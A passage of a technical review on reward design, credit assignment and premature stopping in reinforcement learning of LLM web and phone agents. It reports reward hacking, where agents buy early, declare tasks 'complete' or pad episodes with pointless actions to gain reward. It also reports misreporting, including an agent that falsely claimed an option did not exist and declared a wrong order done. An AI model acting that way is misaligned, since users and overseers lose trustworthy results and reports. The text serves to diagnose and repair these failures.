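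Pages with identical text can also represent different states. WebShop's page text doesn't show which options, such as color, the agent has selected, so buying from the same product page can earn full reward in one attempt and partial reward in another. Comparing attempts by page text alone would credit the difference to the "Buy" click instead of the earlier choice of color.

### Follow a path that another attempt found

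GiGPO scores an action by what happened later in the same attempt. Suppose an agent goes straight to the right product's page in one attempt but buys the wrong size, and in another attempt reaches that page by a detour and buys the right size. GiGPO gives the direct route a return of 0 and the detour a positive return, so it favors the detour.

Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, fix this by joining the attempts into a graph. Each distinct state becomes a node and each valid action an arrow between two nodes. In WebShop, a state includes the options selected so far. The algorithm then works backwards from successful endings to find each state's shortest distance to success, $d(s)$, and assigns the state a potential:

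$$\Phi(s) = \gamma^{\,d(s)}$$

A state with no known path to success has a potential of zero. The reward for an action is the change in potential, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. RewardFlow compares this reward with those of other actions from the same state, and adds the result to GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt. The direct route to the right product earns more than the detour, because another attempt reached success from the product's page.

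The first product's page in the eight-attempt example is four clicks from success, so with $\gamma$ at 0.9 its potential is 0.66. Buying the product ends in failure, which has a potential of 0, so that step gets a reward of −0.66. Leaving for the results page gets +0.07. When RewardFlow compares these rewards, buying gets an advantage of −1.29 and leaving gets +0.77. The four attempts that timed out also left the page, so they get +0.77 for that step. The total is still positive after adding their GRPO advantage of −0.38, so RewardFlow reinforces leaving the first product.

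Part of this reversal comes from treating a half-right purchase as a failure, which would also make GRPO favor leaving, though less strongly. The rest comes from judging a state by the best path found in any attempt, even if the agent rarely manages to follow it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the potential can exceed the state's true value when an action's result is uncertain. This overestimate helps against early termination, but it could also keep an agent searching when success is unlikely.

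The table shows WebShop success rates from their experiments, which used a 15-step limit.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.1% | 49.0% | 65.1% |
| GiGPO | 60.7% | 62.0% | 70.6% |
| RewardFlow | 66.4% | 62.7% | 74.7% |

Both methods clearly beat GRPO, but the difference between them is less certain. At 3 billion parameters it is only 0.7 points, while repeated evaluations of the same trained model varied by 3 points or more. These repeats also don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

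RewardFlow needs a reliable way to recognize when two attempts are in the same state, and at least one successful attempt in the group. If every attempt fails, all potentials are zero and the graph adds nothing.

### Ask another model about each step

Groups without a success are common at the start of training. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, found no success in 14 of the first 16 WebShop groups of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their method, DM-PRM, gets a signal from such groups by using a second model to score each step. The second model takes the log of the attempt, including whether it succeeded, and outputs the probability that the step brought the agent closer to buying a matching product.

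If $p$ is the probability for a step, the step's credit is

$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores in the group. The final advantage is GRPO's advantage plus $wc$, with the weight $w$ set to 0.3 for WebShop.

The choice of the average $\mu$ was critical. Fan and colleagues first averaged over every step in the group. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong thing, so purchases averaged a score of 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches and 0.20 for all steps. The credit therefore rewarded searching and penalized buying in general. In a pilot run, episodes ending in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three training iterations.

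They then compared each step only with steps of the same kind, such as one purchase with another. The credits for each kind sum to zero, so the credit can no longer favor searching over buying as a whole, but it can still favor good purchases over bad ones. Suppose the three early purchases in the example score 0.1, the right purchase scores 0.9, and $\sigma$ is 0.3. The credit lowers the advantage of each early purchase by 0.2 and raises that of the right one by 0.6. Under partial credit, each early purchase would still have a positive advantage of 0.34. With the success-only reward that Fan and colleagues used, the advantage of each early purchase falls from −0.38 to −0.58.

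If every purchase in a group scores equally badly, the credit for all of them is zero. The method then gives the agent no incentive to search longer before buying, but can still train it to write better queries and open better products.

Adding the step scores raised WebShop success from 59.1% to 72.2% with GRPO, from 66.1% to 69.6% with GiGPO, and from 73.8% to 75.9% with GraphGPO, another method that builds a graph from the attempts. The smaller gains with GiGPO and GraphGPO suggest that these methods partly solve the same problem as the step scores.

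The usual WebShop setup also lets agents practice on many of the test tasks. Fan and colleagues found that 91% of one environment's validation goals were training goals for a given group of attempts, because of how a widely used training program shuffles the tasks. When they repeated the comparison on test goals that the agents had never trained on, DM-PRM still did better, reaching 77.0% against GRPO's 69.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, and scores on this split aren't comparable with scores on the usual one.

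### Higher success does not show less haste

Comparing results across papers is a poor way to tell which method is best. Reported success rates for GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, including those mentioned earlier, range from 45.1% to 71.4%, and that gap is larger than any of these methods' improvement over its own baseline. *GraphHCA* (2026), which also assigns credit through a graph, lists 64.1% and 75.4% for GRPO at its two model sizes. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its GRPO and GiGPO results from an earlier paper and trains only one model of each size itself.

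What the agent sees can matter as much as how it gets credit. GraphGPO's program shows the agent a list of the clicks it has already made. When Fan and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO in that program, it succeeded 65.8% of the time, compared with 59.1% in their usual program. This was a single run and the programs may differ in other ways, but the increase is about as large as the one from replacing GRPO with GiGPO.

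Most of these papers report WebShop results as a score, an average reward or a success rate, none of which shows whether the agent bought too early. An agent could succeed more often because it searches longer, writes better queries, or remembers to choose a color. Yao and colleagues' 2022 measurements, which included the number of pages visited, are still more informative on this point.

Fan and colleagues come closest to measuring premature purchases, because they sorted 500 test episodes by how they ended.

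| Ending | GRPO | GiGPO | GRPO with step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct purchase | 59.1% | 66.1% | 72.2% |
| Right product, wrong options or price | 10.5% | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Wrong product, right one had appeared in the results | 14.4% | 10.1% | 7.4% |
| Wrong product, right one had not appeared | 11.3% | 9.3% | 5.1% |
| No purchase | 4.7% | 5.5% | 7.2% |

The fourth row is the best available sign of haste because it shows how often agents bought something before the right product had appeared. Step scores cut this share by more than half, while the share of episodes without a purchase rose. Greater patience would explain both changes. But better search queries would also lower the share in the fourth row, because the right product would appear sooner. The number of steps before each purchase would help to separate the two explanations, but Fan and colleagues don't report it for WebShop.

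Adding step scores to GiGPO also produced a different pattern. Episodes without a purchase fell from 5.5% to 0.9%, while episodes in which the agent bought a wrong product after the right one had appeared rose from 10.1% to 11.5%. Step scores therefore don't always make an agent more reluctant to buy.

Fan and colleagues report that step scores reduced GRPO's average episode from 27.2 steps to 15.7 on household tasks. The agent can't end these tasks by accepting a poor result, and failed episodes run to the 50-step limit, so the shorter average mainly reflects more successes.

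In the *Turn-PPO* experiments, some hasty purchases may have resulted from the prompt rather than the reward. The prompt allowed ten actions and told the agent that buying something close enough mattered more than finding a perfect match. With fewer than three actions left, the agent was to buy the first product on the page. In one published example, the request was for a women's top in red. The agent opened the first result, a men's polo shirt that didn't come in red, and selected black. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly cited the instruction not to search too much.

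### Training can collapse for other reasons

Early termination isn't the only way for GRPO training to go wrong. Li and colleagues found that their runs often collapsed abruptly, especially when Qwen3 wrote long reasoning before each action. They tested several explanations on WebShop:

- Dividing by the standard deviation might make the advantages swing too widely, but removing the division didn't prevent the collapse.
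- The KL penalty might restrict learning too much, but removing it had little effect.
- Each batch might contain too few different tasks. Using more tasks with fewer attempts at each delayed the collapse without preventing it.

They ruled out alternatives and concluded that the collapse came from the shared advantage and the high variance of estimates based on a few attempts. Their results don't separate these two causes. PPO prevented the collapse whether it assigned credit by token (reward 0.54) or by turn (0.55), so the learned critic seems to have mattered more than the unit of credit.

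Two comparisons suggest that premature buying wasn't the main cause. With reasoning switched off, the same Qwen3 model trained stably under GRPO and reached 0.78, although it could buy just as early for the same partial credit. GRPO also collapsed on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with nothing to buy. Long reasoning was clearly part of the problem on WebShop, since even turn-level PPO earned much less with it than without.

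The two failures should look different during training. If an agent settles for early purchases, its reward levels off because it keeps earning partial credit, whereas in a collapse the reward falls suddenly. Reducing the reward for poor purchases is unlikely to fix a sudden fall.

### Step rewards can be hacked too

An agent can also hack the rewards for individual steps. Fan and colleagues showed this on the household tasks by replacing their second model with a simple rule. A step scored 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The agent soon stopped taking actions that had no effect, but it looked around, checked its inventory and examined objects more often. These actions scored 1 without helping with the task. After 60 iterations, the agent succeeded in 11.7% of validation tasks, compared with 32.0% for ordinary GRPO and 71.1%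 with the second model's scores.

A more capable judge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The pilot agent that bought less and less was responding to scores from the same second model. After the first pilot runs, Fan and colleagues also changed the WebShop question to state that repeatedly searching or turning pages without opening a product doesn't count as progress. A designer who uses such a judge for a new task may have to find and close similar loopholes.

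Unlike potential-based shaping, the step scores can change which policy is best. The method credits each action only for its own score, so an agent can gain from a step that looks useful even if it doesn't help complete the task. The weight on the step scores limits this effect. At a weight of 1 on WebShop, the step credit dominated the training and the agent learned to buy late, so the final version used 0.3.

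Fan and colleagues also checked whether agents were learning to get high scores from the judge without completing the tasks. In the first 25 iterations on the household tasks, a failed episode almost never had a higher average step score than the typical successful one. This is reassuring for early training on those tasks, but hacking may appear only after longer training, and they don't report the same check for WebShop. The judge also had access to each episode's outcome, which alone could keep scores low in failed episodes.

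ReBel's reward for accurate beliefs carries a different risk because it favors longer episodes, as in EarlyTerm+. At each step, the agent earns the share of its checkable beliefs that the next page confirms. These rewards are never negative and add up over the remaining steps, so an agent might earn more by revisiting pages whose contents it already knows. The paper's high success rate suggests this didn't dominate training, but the incentive would grow with the weight on the belief reward.

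RewardFlow takes its step rewards from observed successes, so the agent can't earn them by pleasing a judge. These rewards still can't replace the final outcome. On household tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model, Feng and colleagues measured 75.5% success with both whole-attempt and step-level advantages, 59.4% with only the whole-attempt advantage, and 7.0% with only the step-level advantage. Comparing actions from the same state shows which one makes more progress, but an agent in a bad state still gets a positive advantage for the least bad action.

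## Change the starting policy or the available actions

Credit assignment needs successes to work from, and an agent that rarely succeeds may earn more by stopping early. A designer can raise the success rate without changing the reward. In the ten-step task with a penalty of 0.01 per step, continuing breaks even at a 10% success rate. An agent that gets each step right 75% of the time completes only 5.6% of its attempts and does better by stopping, but raising its per-step accuracy to 80% brings completion to 10.7%, which makes continuing worthwhile.

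Demonstrations can provide this gain in skill before reinforcement learning starts. Easier tasks also help. An agent with a 75% chance of success at each step completes 24% of five-step tasks, far above the 5% needed to break even. Removing actions gives the agent fewer ways to go wrong.

### A simulated shopper that only clicked

*Customer-R1* tests demonstrations on the same kind of problem as Shop-R1, predicting a real customer's next action. It uses a filtered version of OPeRA with 527 sessions from 49 people. Of the 5,856 actions, 86.3% are clicks, 10.2% are text inputs and 3.6% are terminations. The model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, also reads a profile of the customer drawn from surveys and interviews.

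The model earns a small reward for a valid format. An exactly correct action adds a reward that depends on its difficulty:

| Correct prediction | Reward |
|---|---|
| Text input | 2,000 |
| Most clicks | 1,000 |
| Click on a product option | 10 |
| Click on reviews or the search button | 1 |
| Terminate | 1 |

These weights are the same with and without SFT. The rewards differ only for a wrong click, which loses the agent 1 point after SFT but nothing without it, because negative rewards made training unstable when reinforcement learning was used alone.

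| Training | Exact match | Action-type macro-F1 | Session-outcome F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 33.4% | 41.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 24.7% | 31.2% | 40.5% |
| SFT only | 35.1% | 72.7% | 66.3% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 39.6% | 78.5% | 79.5% |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three types of action, so rare types count as much as common ones. The last column measures how well the model predicts whether a session ends in a purchase or a departure. (Another table in the paper gives SFT alone a macro-F1 of 75.3% and a session-outcome F1 of 75.9%.)

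Reinforcement learning alone more than tripled the exact-match rate, but the model almost always clicked. In a test with 902 actions, it never predicted termination, although that was the correct action 40 times, and it predicted the correct action type for only 1 of 76 text inputs. A program that always clicked would have a macro-F1 of 31.0%, almost the same as the model's 31.2%.

The model chose purchase, review and search buttons too often. Every session in this dataset ends with either a termination or a click on a purchase-related button, so a model can predict an ending too early without choosing "terminate".

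The reward weights couldn't prevent this, since even 2,000 points for a text input have no effect in groups where the model never tries one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model try rare actions more often, so more groups contain them. If the model predicts a termination 1% of the time when a customer is about to leave, 8% of groups of eight samples contain one. If it predicts one 20% of the time, 83% of groups do.

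The degenerate action is whichever one is common and easy. In Shop-R1's main dataset, terminations made up 27% of the test actions and needed no details, so the model increasingly chose them. Here terminations were rare, and the model increasingly chose clicks. A designer who guards only against "terminate" may miss other shortcuts like this one.

The penalty for wrong clicks complicates the comparison slightly. Suppose the customer typed a query, and the model's eight validly formatted attempts are five wrong clicks and three wrong text inputs. Without the penalty, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. With a 1-point penalty, each text input gets an advantage of 1.29 and each click gets −0.77, so the penalty itself discourages clicking. But SFT alone reached a macro-F1 of over 70% without any reward, so the demonstrations account for most of the difference.

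Under the same penalty, a mistaken termination earns a higher reward than a wrong click. An untrained model gets most clicks wrong, so this could push it towards terminating early. That may be one reason for the instability, which *Customer-R1* doesn't describe in detail.

SFT does not always prevent early termination either, since Shop-R1's smallest model nearly always terminated despite it. The model also needs information that helps predict when a customer will stop. When *Customer-R1* left out the customer profiles, macro-F1 after SFT and reinforcement learning fell from 78.5% to 66.7%, and the model predicted fewer terminations correctly.

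### How much to imitate

Demonstrations also help agents that carry out whole tasks. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on working copies of websites such as a forum and an online store. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, and could end an episode with an "exit" action. The table shows success rates on 165 test tasks for a 3-billion-parameter model.

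| Starting policy | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.1% | slightly lower |
| Imitation of 9,460 demonstrations | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Imitation with long written reasoning | 24.5% | 30.3% |

Exiting early never beat attempting the task under this reward, so the original model's failure to improve was an exploration problem. The model often produced incomplete or malformed actions and rarely earned any reward. If every task were equally hard, a 6.1% success rate would produce at least one success in 40% of groups of eight attempts, compared with 83% of groups at a 20% success rate.

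The last row suggests that a better starting policy doesn't always perform better after training. Wei, Yao and colleagues think the fixed reasoning patterns limited the agent's exploration, though the gap after training is only about six tasks.

*GUI Exploration Lab*, which trains agents to navigate between simulated phone screens, found a similar trade-off. It started single-turn reinforcement learning from models that had imitated the same data for one to five passes. The model with one pass had a lower reward at first but the highest at the end. A designer should therefore stop imitation once the agent succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts.

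Imitation doesn't remove a reward for haste. Yao and colleagues' WebShop agent had learned from human demonstrations before reinforcement learning made it hasty.

### Start with easier tasks

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileGUI-RL*, observe that agents trained with sparse rewards often learn to give up early on difficult tasks. The researchers used a program to explore a simulated Android phone and a language model to turn the program's paths into 1,251 tasks. They kept the 436 tasks that the untrained agent could finish in a text simulation of the phone, and trained it on those with the fewest steps first.

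| Success on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Full method | 30.0% | 44.8% |
| Tasks in random order | 25.0% | 34.0% |
| All 1,251 tasks | 28.5% | 41.0% |

Putting the tasks in random order removed 5.0 of the 8.0 points that training had added for the smaller model, and 10.8 of the 13.3 points for the larger one. Task order mattered more than leaving out the unsuitable tasks. Shi and colleagues don't report how often the agents gave up, so the improvement could come from better navigation as well as more persistence.

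Task difficulty can also rise with the agent's success rate. *Ecom-RLVE* provides shopping environments with twelve settings that control difficulty, including the number of requirements and the share of irrelevant search results. Each environment moves to harder tasks only after the agent reliably passes the current level.

Two published episodes show why this might help. An 8-billion-parameter model completed an order for one item in three turns. When the request had three items, required specific options and contained typos, the same model chose the wrong options. It then claimed that an option it had seen earlier didn't exist, and declared the task done with the wrong items in the cart. In a first run of 300 training steps, the agent progressed to harder levels, but *Ecom-RLVE* reports no comparison with training at a fixed difficulty.

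*A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) instead generates new tasks from the agent's failures in training. Over six rounds, the number of new kinds of error identified fell from 31 to 2. According to the paper, this suggests that further rounds would add little variety.

### Let episodes grow longer

A designer can also begin with a low step limit and raise it during training. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, first tried fixed limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps on web tasks. Their method trains the agent to imitate its successful attempts. With a limit of 5, the agent learned only from quick successes and often stopped too early in tests that allowed 30 steps. With a limit of 20, it learned slowly and at first treated aimless actions, such as clicking random links, as contributing to success.

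They then trained a 12-billion-parameter model with a limit that grew from 10 to 30, and tested it on 427 tasks from real websites.

| Step limit during training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% |
| 10 | 59.1% |
| 30 | 45.2% |
| Growing from 10 to 30 | 64.8% |

Starting with the full 30 steps was worse than not training. The agent kept shortening its attempts under the fixed limit of 10, but under the growing limit its attempts became shorter at first and then longer, as it learned to go back and search again.

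The growing limit did worse on Amazon, where the agent succeeded in 48.3% of tasks, compared with 74.1% for the fixed limit of 10. The size of this gap is uncertain because each site had only about 33 tasks on average. Shen and colleagues noticed that the agent with the growing limit sometimes left a site to search the web when the site's own filters would have worked better. It also still submitted answers that it had recognized as wrong. In one case, it noted that a software project dated from 2021 when the task required 2022, but submitted it anyway.

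The best schedule depends on the task. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, set the limit from the agent's own successes. If $P_{90}$ is the number of steps within which 90% of recent successes finished, the limit $K$ changes as follows:

$$K_{t+1} = 0.9\,K_t + 0.1\,(P_{90} + 10)$$

If $P_{90}$ is 12, a limit of 15 rises to 15.7 and a limit of 50 falls to 47.2. The extra ten steps leave room for attempts longer than those that have succeeded so far.

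With a 14-billion-parameter model, this method completed 77.9% of tasks on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps through code. A fixed limit of 50 reached 65.8%, and a schedule like Shen and colleagues' reached 60.1%. On another benchmark, which tests function calls, a smaller model did worse with that schedule than with a fixed limit of 15 or 50. The new method can't adjust anything until the agent has some successes, so it can't help an agent that always fails.

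*Long-MDR* (2026) raises a research agent's limit to 75 turns for a related reason. Early in training, extra turns mostly make failed attempts longer.

Shen and colleagues rewarded only success, as did Zhang, Meng and colleagues. In shopping tasks where a poor purchase earns partial credit, a low step limit is riskier. It makes the agent more likely to run out of steps, so buying the first product becomes more rewarding relative to searching further. The agent could then learn the habit that the schedule should prevent. With partial credit, starting with short tasks is safer than starting with low limits.

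### Remove the action that ends the task

The most direct fix is to remove the action that ends the episode. In *GUI Exploration Lab*, each task asks the agent to get from one screen to another, and the agent can either click an icon or declare the task "complete". During multi-turn training, an agent with both actions learned to choose "complete" too early and too often, which raised its reward and shortened its outputs. When the researchers trained mostly on clicks, output length stayed stable and the reward rose gradually.

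This account seems to conflict with the paper's stated reward for multi-turn training, which is 1 for reaching the target screen and 0 otherwise. An agent that declared the task complete on the first screen would earn 0, so it would gain nothing by doing so.

The paper's reward for single-turn training could explain the behavior. It gives one point each for the right type of action, the right position, a matching description and a valid format. "Complete" has no position, so it gets that point automatically, and it gets the description point if the agent's explanation mentions the "target page". On a screen where the agent should click, the points would be:

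| Action | Type | Position | Description | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right click | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong click | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "Complete" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The second row assumes that a wrong click also loses the description point, as it usually did in the paper's data. An agent would then gain by choosing "complete" whenever its chance of clicking correctly was below 50%. If the reward instead compared the agent's last output with the last action of a reference solution, which is normally "complete", stopping at once would earn all 4 points, the most that even a perfect agent could earn by navigating.

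The paper attributes the failure to a reward concentrated on the final turn, which is consistent with the second possibility, but it doesn't specify the reward used in the failed run. In a separate stability test, the average multi-turn reward rose from 0.39 to 0.75, which is consistent with the reward for reaching the target. If the failed run used a different reward, removing "complete" may not have been the only change that mattered. Training an agent with both actions and a reward only for reaching the target would show whether the change in reward also mattered.

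A drawback of this repair is that the agent no longer learns when to stop. The simulator can end the episode for it because the target screen is known. On a real phone, the agent has to recognize for itself that it has reached the target.

Earlier training may preserve some of that ability. In a test on real screenshots, an agent trained in the simulator correctly chose "complete" in 221 of 230 cases. But it got only 622 of 971 clicks right, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 349 errors were premature declarations of success.

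*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) uses a scoring method that would reveal this drawback. It checks separately whether the agent produced the required state and whether it also reported the result correctly. An agent that finishes the task but never reports it fails the second check. A designer could restore "complete" later in training, once the agent usually reaches the target, and reward that action only when the environment confirms success.

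*How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (2026) found that training with fewer of the environment's features improved success in the full version, but narrowing what counted as success limited the improvement. Success over 465 test cases rose from 38.7% before training to 51.6% when the reward accepted any correct solution, but only to 41.1% when it accepted a single reference solution. In one group of attempts, seven agents deleted an alarm successfully, but the narrower reward discouraged six of their solutions because they did not follow the reference path.

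### Make the agent wait before it stops

Designers can keep the terminating action but make it harder to use early. Before training any agents, Shen and colleagues asked an agent to reconsider each time it declared a task complete. It changed its action about a quarter of the time, and success on 62 web tasks rose from about 23% to at least 28%, a gain of about three tasks. Repeated checks also led the agent to replace some correct answers with wrong ones.

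Shi and colleagues put a similar pressure into the reward. A failed attempt of $L$ steps, with a limit of 25, earns

$$-\beta\left(1 - \frac{L}{25}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the largest penalty. Quitting after 2 steps costs 92% of it, and quitting after 20 steps costs 20%. Among failures, the quickest one now scores lowest, the reverse of what happens with a fixed penalty per step. But an agent that can't do the task can avoid the penalty by wandering until time runs out, and one that correctly reports an impossible task loses points for doing so promptly.

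Replacing the whole reward with a 1 or 0 lowered the larger model's success rate from 44.8% to 35.5%. That change also removed a bonus for quick successes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

Published tests of a strict minimum number of steps for web or phone agents are hard to find. In the ten-step example, requiring five steps before the agent may stop would give stopping a penalty of 0.05 and halve the break-even success rate to 5%. If steps carry no penalty, the rule doesn't change the break-even rate, and an agent can fill the required steps with pointless clicks. WebShop's built-in minimum of three actions didn't prevent the hasty purchase of the blackout shades.

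## Detect early termination and test a repair

Requiring a minimum number of steps makes episodes longer even if the agent does nothing useful in the extra steps, so episode length alone can't show that a repair worked. A designer needs measurements that distinguish an agent that finishes the task sooner from one that gives up sooner, and the easiest of these require no training.

### Run scripts through the reward

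Before training, the designer can write a few simple policies and calculate what each would earn. Suppose a shopping task has a limit of 15 steps and the designer writes five scripts:

- One quits on the first step.
- One buys the first result in three steps. This is the right product in 10% of tasks and is otherwise worth 0.4 in partial credit.
- One clicks around until time runs out.
- One is a competent shopper that takes ten steps. It buys the right product in 60% of tasks and a product worth 0.4 in the rest.
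- One is the same shopper with mistakes added, so that it finds the right product in only 30% of tasks, about as often as the untrained agent.

The table gives the average return of each script under four rewards. A perfect purchase always earns 1.

| Script | Partial credit | Success only | Success only, 0.1 per step | Wrong purchase loses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit at once | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
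| Buy the first result | 0.46 | 0.10 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Do nothing useful | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Competent shopper | 0.76 | 0.60 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Shopper with mistakes | 0.58 | 0.30 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per step, quitting scores higher than even the competent shopper, so the designer has to change the reward. With a penalty for wrong purchases, the competent shopper scores highest, but the one that makes mistakes scores lower than quitting. That reward suits a skilled agent, but this agent would need demonstrations or a smaller penalty first.

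Partial credit ranks both shoppers highest, but it also ranks buying the first result far above quitting. A customer who wants the right product or nothing would disagree with that ranking, because 90% of those purchases are wrong. The designer has to decide on the intended ranking before looking at the numbers.

GRPO can reinforce the quickest failure in a group however small the step penalty is, even when the averages are ranked correctly. The designer should therefore also run groups of scripted attempts through the advantage calculation, including groups in which every attempt fails.

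### Log how episodes end

During training, the designer should record the length of each episode, the action that ended it, its reward and whether the task was really done. The designer should also count each type of ending separately, because a rise in "infeasible" has a different cause from a rise in "complete" or in timeouts.

| What the logs show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Episodes get shorter and true success rises | The agent is working more efficiently |
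| Episodes get shorter and reward rises, but true success doesn't | An early ending earns too much |
| One terminating action takes over, and reward settles at what that action pays | The agent has locked into stopping |
| Reward falls suddenly | Training has probably collapsed for another reason |
| Episodes run to the time limit and true success stays low | The agent is wandering, perhaps because stopping costs too much |

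These are starting points for an investigation. For example, as the phone agent learned to declare tasks complete too early, its outputs got shorter while its reward rose, so the reward curve alone looked like progress.

Success rates for short and long episodes need careful interpretation, because easy tasks naturally end sooner. Suppose 20% of episodes end within three steps, and 80% of those succeed, compared with 50% of the longer ones. Later in training, 60% of episodes end within three steps, and only 35% of those succeed, compared with 60% of the longer ones. Overall success has fallen from 56% to 45%, even though success among the longer episodes rose. The agent now gives up early on many of the harder tasks, so the tasks it continues with are easier on average.

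True success should be measured with a check that the reward doesn't use, preferably a program that inspects the final state. A language model that reads the log is a poor substitute. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested such judges on AppWorld's simulated apps, where agents signal completion without a closing message. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of successes from failures. The judges treated longer, more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, so padding an episode with pointless steps could fool them.

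### Tell efficiency from quitting

When an agent's episodes get shorter, it may be completing tasks more efficiently or quitting tasks it could have completed by continuing. To tell which, the designer has to compare success on the same tasks before and after the episodes got shorter.

The ROLL Team's *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) describes a WebShop run that looks efficient. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a limit of 50 steps. Success rose from 37% to over 85% on both training and validation tasks, while the average number of actions fell from more than 7 to about 4. Since a purchase takes at least three actions, the trained agent seldom did much more than search, open a product, choose an option and buy. The 2022 WebShop agent's episodes also became much shorter, but its success rate didn't rise.

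The average length may have dropped partly because fewer attempts failed. Suppose successful attempts always take 4 actions and failed ones always take 9. At a success rate of 37%, the average is 7.2 actions, and at 85% it is 4.8, even though neither kind of attempt got shorter. Reporting the two lengths separately would show whether either one changed. The ROLL Team gives only the overall average, so it's unclear whether the agent found quicker routes, and some of the remaining failures could still be hasty purchases.

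Another test is to run the agent with several step limits. If it always stops after three steps, raising the limit from 5 to 30 won't change its success rate. A high success rate that stays the same across limits suggests efficiency. If the rate stays low, that suggests the agent is quitting or has too little skill to use the extra steps.

The step limit can also change which agent looks better. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Kejian Zhu, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on four kinds of task. The trained models had a clear advantage when they could take many turns, but that advantage shrank and sometimes reversed when they could take only a few. A designer who tests a repair only at a low step limit may therefore miss a real improvement.

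Their results also show why a drop in the average score for individual steps is weak evidence that an agent is getting worse at a task. On a coding task, the trained model chose the better action from the same starting state in only 46.8% of cases. After a deliberately inserted error, it chose the better action in 67.3% of cases and went on to succeed 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original model. During training, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331 while the average step score fell by 0.097.

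### Block the ending

The most direct test is to stop the agent from ending the episode and see whether it then succeeds. Each time the agent chooses a terminating action, the designer saves the state of the environment and makes two copies. The designer lets the episode end in one copy, and in the other blocks the terminating action for, say, five steps before restoring it. In a shopping task, the designer has to block "Buy"; in a phone task, the designer has to block both "complete" and "infeasible".

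Suppose the designer does this for 200 tasks. Blocking turns 18 failures into successes and 4 successes into failures, for a net gain of 14 tasks, or 7 percentage points. If blocking made no difference, a split as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur about once in 230 tests. The agent was therefore ending some tasks it had the skill to finish.

If blocking the ending doesn't raise success, the failures probably come from a lack of skill, or five steps weren't enough. Impossible tasks are a useful control because blocking shouldn't help there. A successful repair should also reduce the gain from blocking, because fewer premature endings remain.

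Che and colleagues ran a version of this test by forcing a model to answer questions it had learned to refuse. They found that it could still answer nearly all of them.

Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on a web agent by asking it to reconsider whenever it tried to end the task. They also had the agent think longer at every step, but it then changed its action only 15% of the time. For the same amount of computation, thinking longer gained less than 3%, which was less than asking the agent to reconsider gained. This suggests that the agent benefited from seeing more of the website. But asking it to reconsider also hints that its answer may be wrong, which removing the stop action without comment doesn't do.

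Making an agent stop later sometimes changes only how it fails. In one experiment in *Done, But Not Sure*, agents in simulated homes received a signal when they were too far from an object or something blocked their path. With these signals, Claude Sonnet 4's average episode grew from 6.8 to 10.8 steps and its rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points. But its success rate rose by only 0.9 points and more of its episodes ended without any report, so stopping too early was evidently not its main problem.

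### Benchmarks that a silent agent can pass

A benchmark can hide early termination if it gives credit for doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this fault in tau-bench, where an agent handles requests from simulated customers by reading and changing a database. Some requests break the company's rules, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these, and the benchmark passes the agent if the database is unchanged.

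An agent that returns empty responses passes 19 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks (38%) and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks, at 35%. A total of 35% alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent completed any task that required a change.

Measuring consistency makes the problem worse, because a silent agent gets the same result every time. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that models completed the same airline task in all five attempts 20.8% of the time on average. A silent agent would still score 38% on this stricter measure.

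WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites, has the same fault. Zhu and colleagues found that its automatic judge accepts an empty reply when the correct answer is "N/A". They recommend reporting a trivial agent's score for every benchmark.

Several groups have since corrected tau-bench, but mostly for other faults. *Benchmark*, a page on Princeton HAL's agent leaderboard, lists problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Princeton HAL's cleaned version keeps the other 26. When *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* excluded flawed tasks, the average score for passing five out of five attempts rose to 40.0%. But removing tasks can raise or lower a silent agent's score. Depending on which 24 tasks were removed, a silent agent could pass between 0 and 19 of the remaining 26 (up to 73%).

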